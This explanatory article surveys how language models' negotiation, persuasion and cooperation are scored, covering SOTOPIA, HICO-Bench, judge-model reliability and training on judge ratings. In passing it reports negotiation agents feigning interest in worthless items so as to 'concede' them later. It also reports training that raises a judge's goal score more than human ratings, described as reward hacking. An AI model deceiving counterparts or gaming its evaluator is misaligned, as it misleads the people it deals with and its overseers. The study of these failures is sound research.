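# How language models pursue social goals, and how their persuasion, negotiation and cooperation are scored

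## Social goals and three ways of scoring them

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, and its makers then train it to hold a conversation. People increasingly give these models jobs in which the conversation serves another purpose, such as getting a lower price from a seller, changing someone's opinion or making a plan that suits two colleagues. A *social goal* is an outcome of this kind, which an agent can reach only through what another party does, believes or agrees to. The other party, called the *counterpart*, may be a person, a second model or an ordinary program. An *episode* is one complete interaction between them, from the first turn until they reach an agreement, one of them leaves or they run out of turns.

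Social goals are hard to score because success depends on how the model's messages affect the other party. Researchers therefore compute a result from the rules of a game, measure a change in people, or have someone (often another model) read the transcript and rate it.

A social goal is *explicit* if the agent's instructions state it. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a role-play environment for testing models, gives the example of an antique chair priced at $100. The buyer's private instructions are to get it for $80, and the seller's are to sell it for $90. An *implicit* goal is one that the instructions leave out. For example, two friends sharing a blanket both want to stay warm, but they also need to respect each other's space and remain friends, which nobody has to tell them. A friend who takes the whole blanket and offends the other has done badly because the friendship mattered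 too.

A goal can also be implicit because a model tends towards it without being asked. When Zhou and colleagues had players agree on music to listen to, OpenAI's GPT-4 tended to propose that each side pick a few songs, while people insisted on their own choice. Such a habit may or may not count as a goal, but it affects the result as a goal would.

### Fluent dialogue and goal-directed competence

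Pursuing a social goal well takes different abilities from producing fluent dialogue that is natural, relevant and in character. A model must find out what its counterpart wants, choose moves that help several turns later, stay within its limits, and leave at the right time.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reply that sounds kind but can be the wrong plan. Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch, and Leo tells her not to worry, he'll take over. If Maya can attend and only wanted someone to look over her slides, Leo's plan is wrong, and he could have found that out by asking. The paper's benchmark, HICO-Bench, has two versions of every scenario. They differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend, chosen so that no plan is right in both. An agent that makes the same offer each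 time must fail at least one version.

Leaving and planning ahead are also visible in transcripts. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in three ways: replying directly, reasoning privately before each reply, and conversing through the interface that the models normally use to call software tools, with their earlier reasoning kept in view. In one role, the agent invites someone on a weekend trip and is refused. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash asked about the other person's existing plans in 3 of 15 episodes when it replied directly and in 9 of 15 when it used the tool interface. The group picked this role because the tool interface had helped there, so the counts illustrate the behaviour but are weak evidence of how common it is. Across all the role-plays, Qwen chose to leave in 52% of episodes with private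 reasoning and 78% with the tool interface, sometimes after succeeding and sometimes after giving up.

### An early case: *Deal or No Deal?*

The gap predates today's chatbots. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two online workers divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each worker saw only their own point values, which made the whole pile worth 10 points to them. After ten turns they could give up, in which case both got nothing. The researchers then trained a small neural network to imitate the workers by predicting the next word of a dialogue, given one side's values.

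About three quarters of the model's messages to a copy of itself repeated sentences from the training data, and nearly all of the new ones were fluent when read alone. But Lewis and colleagues found it "overly willing to compromise" in negotiations. They suggest one likely cause is that there are few ways to write "ok, deal" and many ways to write a counter-offer. Any particular acceptance therefore tends to be more probable than any particular counter-offer, so a network that favours probable words will lean towards accepting.

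They tried two remedies. In reinforcement learning, the network bargained with a fixed copy of the imitation model, and each update strengthened the choices that had led to more points. In "rollouts", a form of planning, the network drafted ten candidate messages at each turn, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each, and sent the message with the best expected score. Against people on new scenarios, the results were these:

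| System | Points over all episodes (system v. person) | Points in agreed deals only | Episodes that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 v. 5.8 | 6.2 v. 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 6.4 v. 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 7.1 v. 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 8.0 v. 7.1 | 57.2% |

Training on the outcome cured the softness against the imitation model, which the reinforcement-learning system beat by 7.1 points to 4.2, but not against people. There it narrowed the gap but left the system with fewer points than before, and the system outscored its human partners only when planning was added. Even then it scored no more than the imitation model had (4.6 against 4.7), because over 40% of its episodes ended without a deal. The imitation model with planning and no outcome training had the highest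 average.

The people in these episodes often chose to score zero points rather than give in to a partner that kept rephrasing the same demand. The simulated partner in training had been far more willing to give in.

### Outcomes computed from rules

Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. Those are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. The $40 between them is the *bargaining range*, which the literature calls the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). At an agreed price *p*, the buyer's *surplus share* is

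(100 − *p*) / (100 − 60)

and the seller has the rest. At $70 the buyer captures $30 of the $40, or 75%, and the seller $10, or 25%. A fluent and courteous buyer who pays $95 has also "made a deal", and has captured 12.5%. The *agreement rate*, the share of episodes that end in a deal, treats the two buyers as equals. It would even credit a buyer who paid $105, who should have left. And if the seller's floor were $110, no price would suit both sides and the right result would be no deal.

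In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with a programmed counterpart whose reservation price and temperament the evaluators knew but the models did not. Where a deal was possible, eleven of the models closed at least 97% of the time, yet their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%, with failed deals counted as zero. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals (99.9%) but had the smallest share of the eleven. A mechanical rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer also closed 99.9% of deals and took 39% of the surplus.

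The average share is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share within agreed deals, so a model can offset a lower value of one with a higher value of the other. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had an agreement rate of only 95% but took an average of 72% of the range in its agreed deals, which placed it second overall.

When no price suited both sides, twelve of the thirteen models never closed a deal, and the other almost never did. Some, including GLM-5.1, still made offers beyond their own limits.

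Chen and colleagues found the same pattern without changing the model. They ran Qwen3.8-Flash as a buyer in three ways, and the agreement rate stayed between 91% and 92%. The buyer's margin rose from 0.40 to 0.51 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the midpoint between the two sides' target prices and 1 is the buyer's target.

A computed outcome can mislead about which side was responsible for it, though the figure itself is hard to dispute. Zhang and colleagues object that when two language models bargain, the price depends on both, and a good result may only mean that the other one conceded easily. The 2017 reinforcement-learning system, for example, scored 7.1 points against a model but 4.3 against people. Points also don't show how an agent got them. Lewis and colleagues saw their systems feign interest in a worthless item so as to "concede" it later, and a deal won that way scores the same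 as an honest one. Computing the outcome also requires knowing both sides' private values, which the designers of a game know but hardly anyone knows in a real sale.

Researchers also have to decide whose points to count. In a *social dilemma*, each player gains by defecting (taking more or giving less than a fair share), but all of them do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Neighbours who share one well in a drought face a social dilemma, as do the players of a public goods game, its usual laboratory version. A high individual score in such a situation may mean that cooperation has broken down, so researchers have to look at the group's total too.

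### Changes measured in people

When the goal is to change somebody's mind, no rule can determine the result, so researchers have to ask people or watch what they do. The *persuasive effect* is the difference in opinion or behaviour between people who met the persuader and people in a control condition. A *control condition* is a group that goes through the same study without the persuasion, for instance by chatting with the model about something unrelated. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the news, the questionnaire and everything else that shifts opinions should affect both groups alike, and any remaining difference should be due to the persuader.

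One weakness of these scores is that researchers don't always measure the outcome they care about. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies, whose measures included attitude change, intentions, support for a policy, compliance with a request and how persuasive people thought a message was. These measures are not interchangeable, because a person can call a message convincing, partly to be agreeable, and not act on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier experiments with human participants for measuring only belief and not counting how often the models used manipulative cues. A study may therefore measure a real effect without showing whether good evidence or pressure produced it. Researchers have since measured behaviour itself, as in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political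 actions* (2026).

Because recruiting people is slow, many studies use a *simulated listener*, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. Chen and colleagues did this with a charity appeal, using models with assigned personas as the donors. The average gift out of a $2 payment rose from $0.63 when Qwen replied directly to $0.76 when it replied through the tool interface, but no money changed hands. Such a result is evidence about people only to the extent that the simulated listener reacts as people do.

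Evidence is mixed on whether models can judge what changes people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change a mind with cases where people had confirmed that it did or didn't. Every model agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. The models gave more weight than people to staying on topic and to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that a model's scores for debate dialogues between humans separated those that shifted a viewpoint from those that did not. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can rank dialogues well but set the threshold for "persuaded" in the wrong place, and because a whole dialogue offers more clues than a single argument. Neither result justifies reporting a simulated listener's change of mind as a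 persuasive effect.

### Ratings by a judge

A *judge model* is a language model that reads a transcript and rates it. A human reader can do the same job more slowly. Ratings work for nearly any situation, including the blanket example, which has no price or survey to use as a score. SOTOPIA's judge scores seven dimensions, including how far the agent reached its goal and how believable it was, meaning how natural and true to its character.

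Ratings of manner, such as fluency, stop being informative once every model talks well. In the emotional-support conversations of Chen and colleagues, both models scored 3.00 for fluency on a scale from 0 to 4 under all three conditions, while Qwen's overall preference score rose from 1.47 to 1.90.

Kang and colleagues found that even ratings of the goal itself can be unreliable. After each conversation in HICO-Bench, both agents separately write down the plan they think they agreed on. A program tests whether the two records match and satisfy everyone's private conditions, and a judge model tests whether the conversation supports the plan. Of the conversations that the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10 for reaching the goal, 36% failed this check. Leaving out the weakest of the thirteen models, believability ratings ranged only from 8.6 to 9.0, which barely separates the models, while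 success on the check ranged from 50% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but passed the check on only 52% of tasks, compared with 83% for Gemini.

The 36% figure warrants some caution because every model played opposite the same small partner, Qwen3-8B, and a plan fails if the partner writes it down wrongly. Half of the check also relies on a judge model's verdict. In a small pilot, two human annotators agreed with the program every time and with the judge model on 82% of cases. The judge model, Qwen3.8-Max, also gave the generous goal ratings. In many conversations, the same model therefore gave a high mark for reaching the goal but found a fault when instructed to look for particular faults and quote the evidence.

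## SOTOPIA: role-played social goals scored by a language model

HICO-Bench adapts its situations from SOTOPIA, a role-play environment, and also takes its ratings for goals and believability from it. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built SOTOPIA in 2023 because many tests of social skill at the time asked models fixed questions, and most conversational tests covered only one kind of task. They wanted one environment in which the same model had to persuade, haggle, compete and cooperate. Researchers still use SOTOPIA's scenarios and scoring, so its faults carry over to much later work.

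### How an episode is built

Each episode combines a scenario and two characters, each with a private goal. The collection has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. GPT-4 drafted them, partly from examples in older datasets (ten scenarios began as items from *Deal or No Deal?*). The researchers corrected the drafts by hand and discarded about a tenth of the scenarios.

Both players know the scenario, but neither sees the other's goal. How much they know about each other depends on their relationship. A character's profile covers age, occupation, personality, values and decision-making style, plus some public information and a secret. Relatives, friends and romantic partners can read each other's whole profile except the secret. Acquaintances see only the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see nothing.

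The profile can change which approach works best. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. Saying that texting is bad manners may work if the partner values conformity, while a particularly caring partner may respond better to hearing how the texting makes the other person feel.

The players take turns, with a limit of 20 turns in all because people could normally finish within that number. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture such as a smile, take a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave, which ends the episode. Everything happens in text, so gestures and physical actions are described in writing.

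Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the two friends and their blanket, this time with opposed goals. The friends are camping on a cold night, and one is told to keep the only blanket while the other is told to get his friend to share it. The second friend asks for the blanket, then suggests sharing it, but the first says he isn't comfortable being that close. The second says he will put on more clothes, does so and moves away. The first friend has reached his goal, though he may have hurt the friendship, and the second has failed.

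Each scenario has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks. Four models played these tasks in every pairing: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat and MosaicML's MPT-30b-chat.

### Seven ratings and their mean

After each episode, GPT-4, as the judge model, rates both players on all seven dimensions and writes a reason for each score. The last column shows GPT-4's average scores as a player in 2023.

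| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the player reached the goal in its instructions | 7.62 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the player behaved naturally and in character | 9.28 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the player learned something new and important | 3.73 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie between the players, or the player's reputation, got better or worse | 1.94 |
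| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the player gained or lost | 0.81 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the player gave away something it should have hidden | −0.14 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the player broke laws or norms | −0.07 |

The goal completion score measures success at the explicit goal. The scores for knowledge, relationship, finances, secrets and social rules represent implicit goals. Believability is closer to a score for acting than for either kind of goal, and fluent dialogue counts directly towards it.

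Some of the dimensions overlap. In the bargaining scenarios, the explicit goal is a price, so a good deal can raise both the goal score and the financial score. In another set of scenarios, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a mutual friend, so achieving the goal means gaining knowledge.

The overall score is the plain mean of the seven. For GPT-4 that is

(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 − 0.14 − 0.07) / 7 = 23.17 / 7 = 3.31

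Every scale is ten points wide, but the scales have different minimums and maximums. The best possible mean is 40/7, or 5.71, and the worst is −30/7, or −4.29, so a mean of 3.31 is better than it looks. Zero is the top score for both discretion and manners, so perfect behavior on them adds nothing to the total. Most of a good total has to come from the three scales that run from 0 to 10. They supply 89% of GPT-4's sum, and believability alone supplies 40%.

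Believability makes up a large part of the sum, but it did little to separate the two best models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored 9.15 on believability, almost the same as GPT-4. Of the 2.64 points between the two models' sums, believability accounts for 0.13 and goal completion for 1.17. Believability mattered much more for MPT, the weakest model, which struggled to hold a conversation and scored only 6.17.

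Equal weights also have the odd result that a player who fails completely but learns a great deal of new information gets the same mean as one who succeeds completely and learns nothing, if the other five scores are equal. Overall scores from different papers may not be on quite the same scale. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) still uses the plain mean but lists the financial scale as 0 to 10, which would raise the highest possible score to 6.43.

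A model's scores also depend on its partner. Zhou and colleagues found that a weak partner tended to worsen a stronger model's performance. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama-2 were trying to find a mutual friend. Llama-2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's questions, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed the task. The averages in the table pool GPT-4's episodes with all its partners, including MPT, so a different set of partners would change them even if GPT-4 played the same way.

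### How far the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues sampled about 200 episodes, of which 42 had at least one human player. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and accepted 43 of 235 after a qualification task. Two raters scored each episode without knowing whether a person or a model had played a character.

The raters agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.503 after the researchers merged the eleven possible marks into five groups. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their disagreement limits how closely any judge could match them.

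The correlations between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings varied a lot. The last two columns compare the average scores that the GPT-4 judge and human raters gave GPT-4 as a player.

| Dimension | Correlation, model players | Correlation, human players | GPT-4's mark from the judge | GPT-4's mark from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 7.62 | 7.30 |
| Finances | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
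| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 9.28 | 7.63 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 3.73 | 3.11 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not given | −0.14 | −0.27 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two sets of ratings have in common. For model players, that share is about half for goal completion, a fifth for believability and a twentieth for secrets. The figure for secrets may be low partly because most players scored close to zero on it, so the ratings had little variation to share.

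A correlation also doesn't measure leniency, and the judge was lenient. When it disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score, and for secrets and social rules its scores were often higher than any human rater's. This partly explains the near-perfect averages on those two dimensions. Zhou and colleagues did find models revealing secrets. In one case, the model did so at the start of a conversation in which it was supposed to persuade a close friend to confess.

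As a judge, GPT-4 differed most from the human raters on believability. It gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 average scores of 9.28, 9.15 and 8.10, while the human raters gave them 7.63, 6.80 and 4.28. The comparison is rough because the human averages come from a sample and leave out MPT, but the human scores varied much more between these models than GPT-4's scores did. Both ranked the models in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring given that GPT-4 also drafted the scenarios and played in them.

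GPT-4's scores correlated less with human ratings on most dimensions when the players were people. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 can, with some caution, stand in for human raters on most dimensions when the players are models, but only on goal completion when they are people.

Later evidence about such judges is mixed. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games, including Werewolf and the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose rules determine who wins. When a judge model scored the transcripts with SOTOPIA's questions, it agreed with the actual result in 92.5% of comparisons between two players. That is impressive, but a judge can often tell who won from a game's transcript, which it can't do with a conversation between friends. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on SOTOPIA, turned to games because they consider judge models costly, subjective and noisy.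 In *SocialArena* (2026), by contrast, every judge model fell well short of individual human annotators, who matched an expert panel's verdict on questions of social skill 84% of the time.

Today's models also score close to the maximum on the goal scale. In the HICO-Bench results of Kang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) averaged 9.12 out of 10 for reaching its goal, and GPT-6 Astra (2026) averaged 9.75. The gap was much wider on the stricter check of the agreed plan, where GPT-4o passed 51% of tasks and Astra passed 81%. These figures come from adapted scenarios and a different judge model, so they aren't comparable with the 7.62 from 2023, but they suggest that the goal rating no longer separates good models from very good ones.

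### People and GPT-4 on 20 hard tasks

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues also had people play the characters. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result is one of the clearest cases of a model that talked as well as people did but was less successful at achieving its social goals.

SOTOPIA used 20 tasks that looked especially hard for GPT-4. These had the widest gap between an estimate of a very good result for any of the models (the average plus three standard deviations) and an estimate of a very bad one for GPT-4 (its average minus three standard deviations). SOTOPIA collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people. The players didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

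| Player and partner | Goal, GPT-4 as judge | Goal, human raters | Believability, GPT-4 as judge | Believability, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 4.85 | 5.25 | 9.25 | 8.48 |
| Person with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 | 9.15 | 8.53 |
| Person with a person | 6.15 | 6.05 | 9.10 | 8.43 |

People scored about a point higher than GPT-4 on achieving their goals and were indistinguishable from it on believability. The goal difference barely shows in the overall score, the mean of the judge's seven ratings, which is 2.59 for GPT-4, 2.68 for people playing with GPT-4 and 2.72 for people playing with each other. A one-point lead on one dimension raises the mean by only a seventh of a point, and small differences on the other dimensions offset part of that.

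The transcripts suggest some reasons. When GPT-4 had to buy something for a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so any further haggling could only push the price above its target. A person in the same position opened at $400. If the seller asks for $500 and the two meet halfway, opening at $454 leads to a price of $477, while opening at $400 leads to $450.

GPT-4 was also quicker than people to compromise, as in the choice of music. It was wordier too, averaging 45.5 words a turn compared with 16.8 for people. Much of the difference came from its habit of restating what the other player had said before answering, which people rarely did. Counsellors call this active listening, and it may well make a conversation seem natural to a judge. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on human feedback making the model too eager to help.

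These explanations come from reading transcripts. Nobody counted how often GPT-4 opened at its target or tested whether a lower opening would have closed the gap. The restating in particular may not have made GPT-4 any worse at reaching its goals, since the only evidence is that the wordier player did worse.

The sample is small, and its scores aren't fully independent, because the same 20 tasks recur and the two players in a conversation affect each other. Zhou and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in goal scores, but with so few tasks, a handful of unusual ones could change the size of the gap. They also looked for tasks where GPT-4 might do badly, but not for tasks where people might, so the gap over all 450 tasks could be smaller or absent.

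The judge's weakness in rating human players affects these results less than one might expect. Goal completion is the only dimension on which its ratings of human players agreed well with the human raters' (a correlation of 0.78), and the human raters found the same gap themselves. The judge's believability ratings of human players are hardly reliable, with a correlation of 0.27, but the human raters also found no gap on that dimension.

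People's persistence may have slightly lowered their scores on social rules. When people were paired with GPT-4, the language model that scored the conversations gave them an average of −0.60 on social rules and gave GPT-4 an average of zero. Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving people −0.70 and GPT-4 −0.38. People and GPT-4 scored about the same on relationships.

Later papers use the name SOTOPIA-hard for a larger set of tasks. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) uses 14 hard scenarios with five pairs of characters each, or 70 cases. Recent scores on the hard tasks, including those of models trained on SOTOPIA's ratings, are therefore not directly comparable with the human scores from 2023.

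### One model writing both sides

SOTOPIA shows each player its own goal but not the other player's. Researchers often simulate conversations more simply, by giving a single model both characters' goals and having it write the whole dialogue. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this shortcut changes the scores.

Researchers ran SOTOPIA's scenarios in three ways. In "script" mode, one model saw everything and wrote the full conversation at once. In "agents" mode, two copies of the model played one character each and saw only what that character would know. "Mindreaders" mode was the same, except that each copy could also read the other character's goal and secrets. GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B each completed 450 episodes in every mode, and GPT-4 judged the episodes.

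GPT-3.5 averaged 6.95 for goal completion as separate agents, 7.45 as mindreaders and 8.44 as a scriptwriter. Mixtral averaged 7.49, 8.30 and 8.40. Mindreading thus accounts for nearly all of Mixtral's advantage as a scriptwriter over separate agents, but only about a third of GPT-3.5's. The rest presumably comes from one model writing both characters, which lets it make them cooperate.

Believability scores stayed between 9.22 and 9.35 for both models in all three modes. But when human readers compared pairs of dialogues, they found the scripts clearly more natural than the conversations between agents, which were long-winded and repetitive. Believability also includes staying in character, so it isn't the same as naturalness. Still, the judge gave GPT-3.5 exactly 9.35 for both kinds of dialogue, despite the difference readers noticed.

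In the bargaining scenarios, 94% of the scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of the conversations between agents, who tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. The scripts succeeded more often because a model writing both characters can have them agree without either persuading the other.

In the mutual-friend scenarios, each character has a list of friends, with their hobbies and employers, and one name is on both lists. In one script, a character makes brief small talk and then asks "do you know Jacob?", picking the right name out of five even though it had no way of knowing whom to ask about. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script, compared with 39% of the way through a conversation between agents.

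Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 such scripts and had it play a single character again. Its dialogue became shorter, and readers no longer reliably preferred the scripts to its dialogue. It also closed sales in 93% of bargaining episodes, up from 30%. The group attributes this to the model copying the scripts' agreeable style, because they saw agents reach agreement without really negotiating. In the search for a mutual friend, the model copied the habit of naming someone straight away, but it was only guessing because it lacked the information the scriptwriter had. In one example, it asked about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom the other character knew.

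The model's average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93. The paper is inconsistent about where the gain came from. According to the main text, the model improved in bargaining and barely improved in finding friends, but an appendix table shows its goal score falling from 6.00 to 2.73 in bargaining and rising from 5.86 to 9.78 in finding friends. The sales figures are easier to rely on, and tripling the agreement rate without bargaining better is weak evidence of skill.

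A goal score from a simulated conversation therefore means little unless the reader knows how many models wrote the conversation and what each could see. Papers don't always report this. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known simulation by Park and colleagues (2023) to find out. They propose that researchers publish a short standard description, a "simulation card", with every such study.

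### When one side is hard to understand

SOTOPIA's characters generally say what they mean, which makes their task easier. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses SOTOPIA's scenarios but makes one of the two characters hard to understand. In one version, the character speaks vaguely and leaves out what "it" refers to. In the second, the obstacle is cultural, so "We'll think about it" is a refusal that sounds like a postponement. In the third, the character is too upset to explain anything properly.

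GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the difficult character, with instructions on how to be difficult. The model under test played the other one and got no warning. There were 180 episodes for each kind of barrier and 180 without any. GPT-4o judged the results, using four of SOTOPIA's dimensions and two new ones, each on a scale from 1 to 5: how far the players understood each other, and how much confusion remained at the end. With GPT-4o-mini also in the tested role, the averages were these:

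| Partner's speech | Goal completion | Believability | Relationship | Mutual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.60 | 8.78 | 3.41 | 4.56 |
| Vague | 5.61 | 7.58 | 1.91 | 1.76 |
| Culturally mismatched | 5.35 | 7.70 | 1.95 | 2.41 |
| Emotional | 5.25 | 7.76 | 1.61 | 2.03 |

The other three models, all small with freely available weights, showed broadly the same pattern. Xuan and colleagues conclude that social reasoning is more fragile than goal pursuit, because relationship scores fell by 45% on average and mutual understanding by 52%, while goal completion and knowledge fell by 20–30%.

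That conclusion looks sound for mutual understanding. For relationships, it depends on percentages, which mean little on a scale from −5 to 5 because the same drop in points is a larger percentage when the starting score is closer to zero. The relationship and goal completion scales both span ten points, and goal scores fell by more points, an average of 1.8 across the four models and three barriers, compared with 1.3 for relationships.

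Another oddity is that a player could score 5.61 for its goal in conversations where mutual understanding averaged 1.76, close to the bottom of the scale. Some goals don't need much understanding; a player can refuse to lend a blanket, for example, without knowing why the other person wants it. But given Kang and colleagues' findings on generous goal ratings, some of those points may be for progress that was only apparent.

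The new ratings agreed well with human ones. Six annotators read 120 of the conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.8 for both confusion and understanding. This was higher than the correlation for GPT-4's ratings of model players on any dimension in 2023. The annotators also correctly identified the type of barrier, or its absence, in 68% of cases, so the characters were difficult in roughly the intended way.

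Telling the tested model to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase what it had heard made almost no difference. The understanding score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was 4.45 with a partner who spoke normally and 1.91 with a vague one, and with these instructions the latter score was 1.90. Further training helped only slightly more. Xuan and colleagues tested only models with these difficult partners, who were instructed to do things like withhold confirmation, so it is hard to say how much of the lost understanding a patient person would have recovered.

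## Training models to score higher: a judge's rating and a computed price

Researchers can use a score to train a model as well as to measure it. They reward the model for high ratings or good prices, and training makes the behavior that earned the reward more likely. That behavior may be a better way of pursuing the goal, but it may also be a style that the judge model overrates, or an opening offer that works only on the counterpart used in training. When a score rises without the ability it is meant to measure, researchers call it *reward hacking*. To detect it, they have to check the model against something not used in training, such as human ratings or a new counterpart.

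### Imitating highly rated episodes

Of SOTOPIA's seven ratings, goal completion agreed best with human raters, so it was the natural one to train on. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used it to train Mistral-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios for each round of training, and ten pairs of characters played each one. At first, GPT-4 played both characters and also rated how far each had reached its goal. Mistral then learned to imitate the higher-rated episodes, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Next, the resulting model played both characters and trained on the 20% of its own episodes that GPT-4 rated highest. This training only makes the model more likely to say the kind of thing said in those episodes, without any explanation of why they scored well.

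On SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios, Mistral's goal rating rose from 5.07 to 7.27 after imitation and to 7.62 after both training stages, matching GPT-4's score. The two scores may not be comparable, because Mistral's partner was always GPT-3.5, while all seven of GPT-4's averages in the comparison are identical to its 2023 averages, which cover episodes with four different partners.

People then rated 28 episodes per model, taken from 14 hard scenarios. For the same episodes, the average goal scores were these:

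| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B as released | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best episodes | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Both, in that order: imitation, then its own episodes | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

The full training raised Mistral's score from the judge by 2.46 points, almost closing the gap to GPT-4. Human ratings rose by 1.40 points, a little over half as much, and still put Mistral about a point behind GPT-4.

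The judge's excess grew on goal completion, the rating that the training had selected for, but on believability it fell from 3.00 points for the original Mistral to 1.91 for the fully trained one. This suggests the training exploited something in the goal rating, since a general bias toward the model would have increased the excess on both. Most of the increase on goal completion came with imitation alone, even though the excess for GPT-4's own episodes was only 0.64. Perhaps Mistral copied the manner of GPT-4's successful episodes more easily than the judgment behind them, but nobody tested this.

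These results are imprecise because each model had only 28 episodes. On goals, the human raters scored the trained Mistral above the original and GPT-4 above the trained Mistral, but neither difference was statistically significant, though the first was close (p = 0.059 and p = 0.21). They did rate the trained Mistral significantly higher than the original on believability, relationships and social rules. The near-tie between the trained Mistral and GPT-4 on the judge's scores was also partly luck. On a larger set of 140 hard episodes, which only the judge rated, the trained model averaged 5.34 and GPT-4 averaged 5.92.

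### Rewarding single messages

An episode's rating says little about which messages earned it. A buyer may bargain well for five turns and then give everything away in the sixth, and training on the whole episode treats all six alike. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, address this by dividing up the credit. A language model reads the finished conversation and gives each message a fraction between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The message's reward is

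*r* = *G* × *A*

where *G* is the episode's goal score and *A* is the fraction. In an episode with a goal score of 9, a message with a fraction of two thirds would earn 6. Yu and colleagues calculate the same kind of reward for the relationship and for knowledge gained, put the three on a common scale and average them.

These rewards depend on how the conversation ended, so the group trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict a message's reward from the conversation up to that point. The agent, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate episodes between copies of a GPT model. It then wrote messages for many points in such conversations, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce those that the reward model scored highly.

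Letting the language model see the whole conversation before it assigned credit made a large difference. On the hard scenarios, with an imitation-trained partner, the agent trained this way averaged 7.81 for its goal, compared with 6.76 after imitation alone. When the language model had to assign credit without seeing the rest of the conversation, reinforcement learning added nothing (6.69). Giving every message the episode's full score made the agent worse (5.61).

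Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score to 7.24, about as much as rewarding only the goal (7.21). Getting along with people may help in reaching goals, or a pleasant tone may raise both scores regardless of the result.

Human ratings help a little in deciding between them:

| Training | Goal, GPT-4o as judge | Goal, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Message rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
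| Message rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Switching from SOTOPIA-π's method to rewards for single messages raised the judge's and human raters' goal scores by about the same amount. Adding relationship and knowledge to the rewards then raised the judge's score by another 0.60, but the human raters' score by only 0.09. Most of that 0.60 gain seems to reflect a better fit to the judge.

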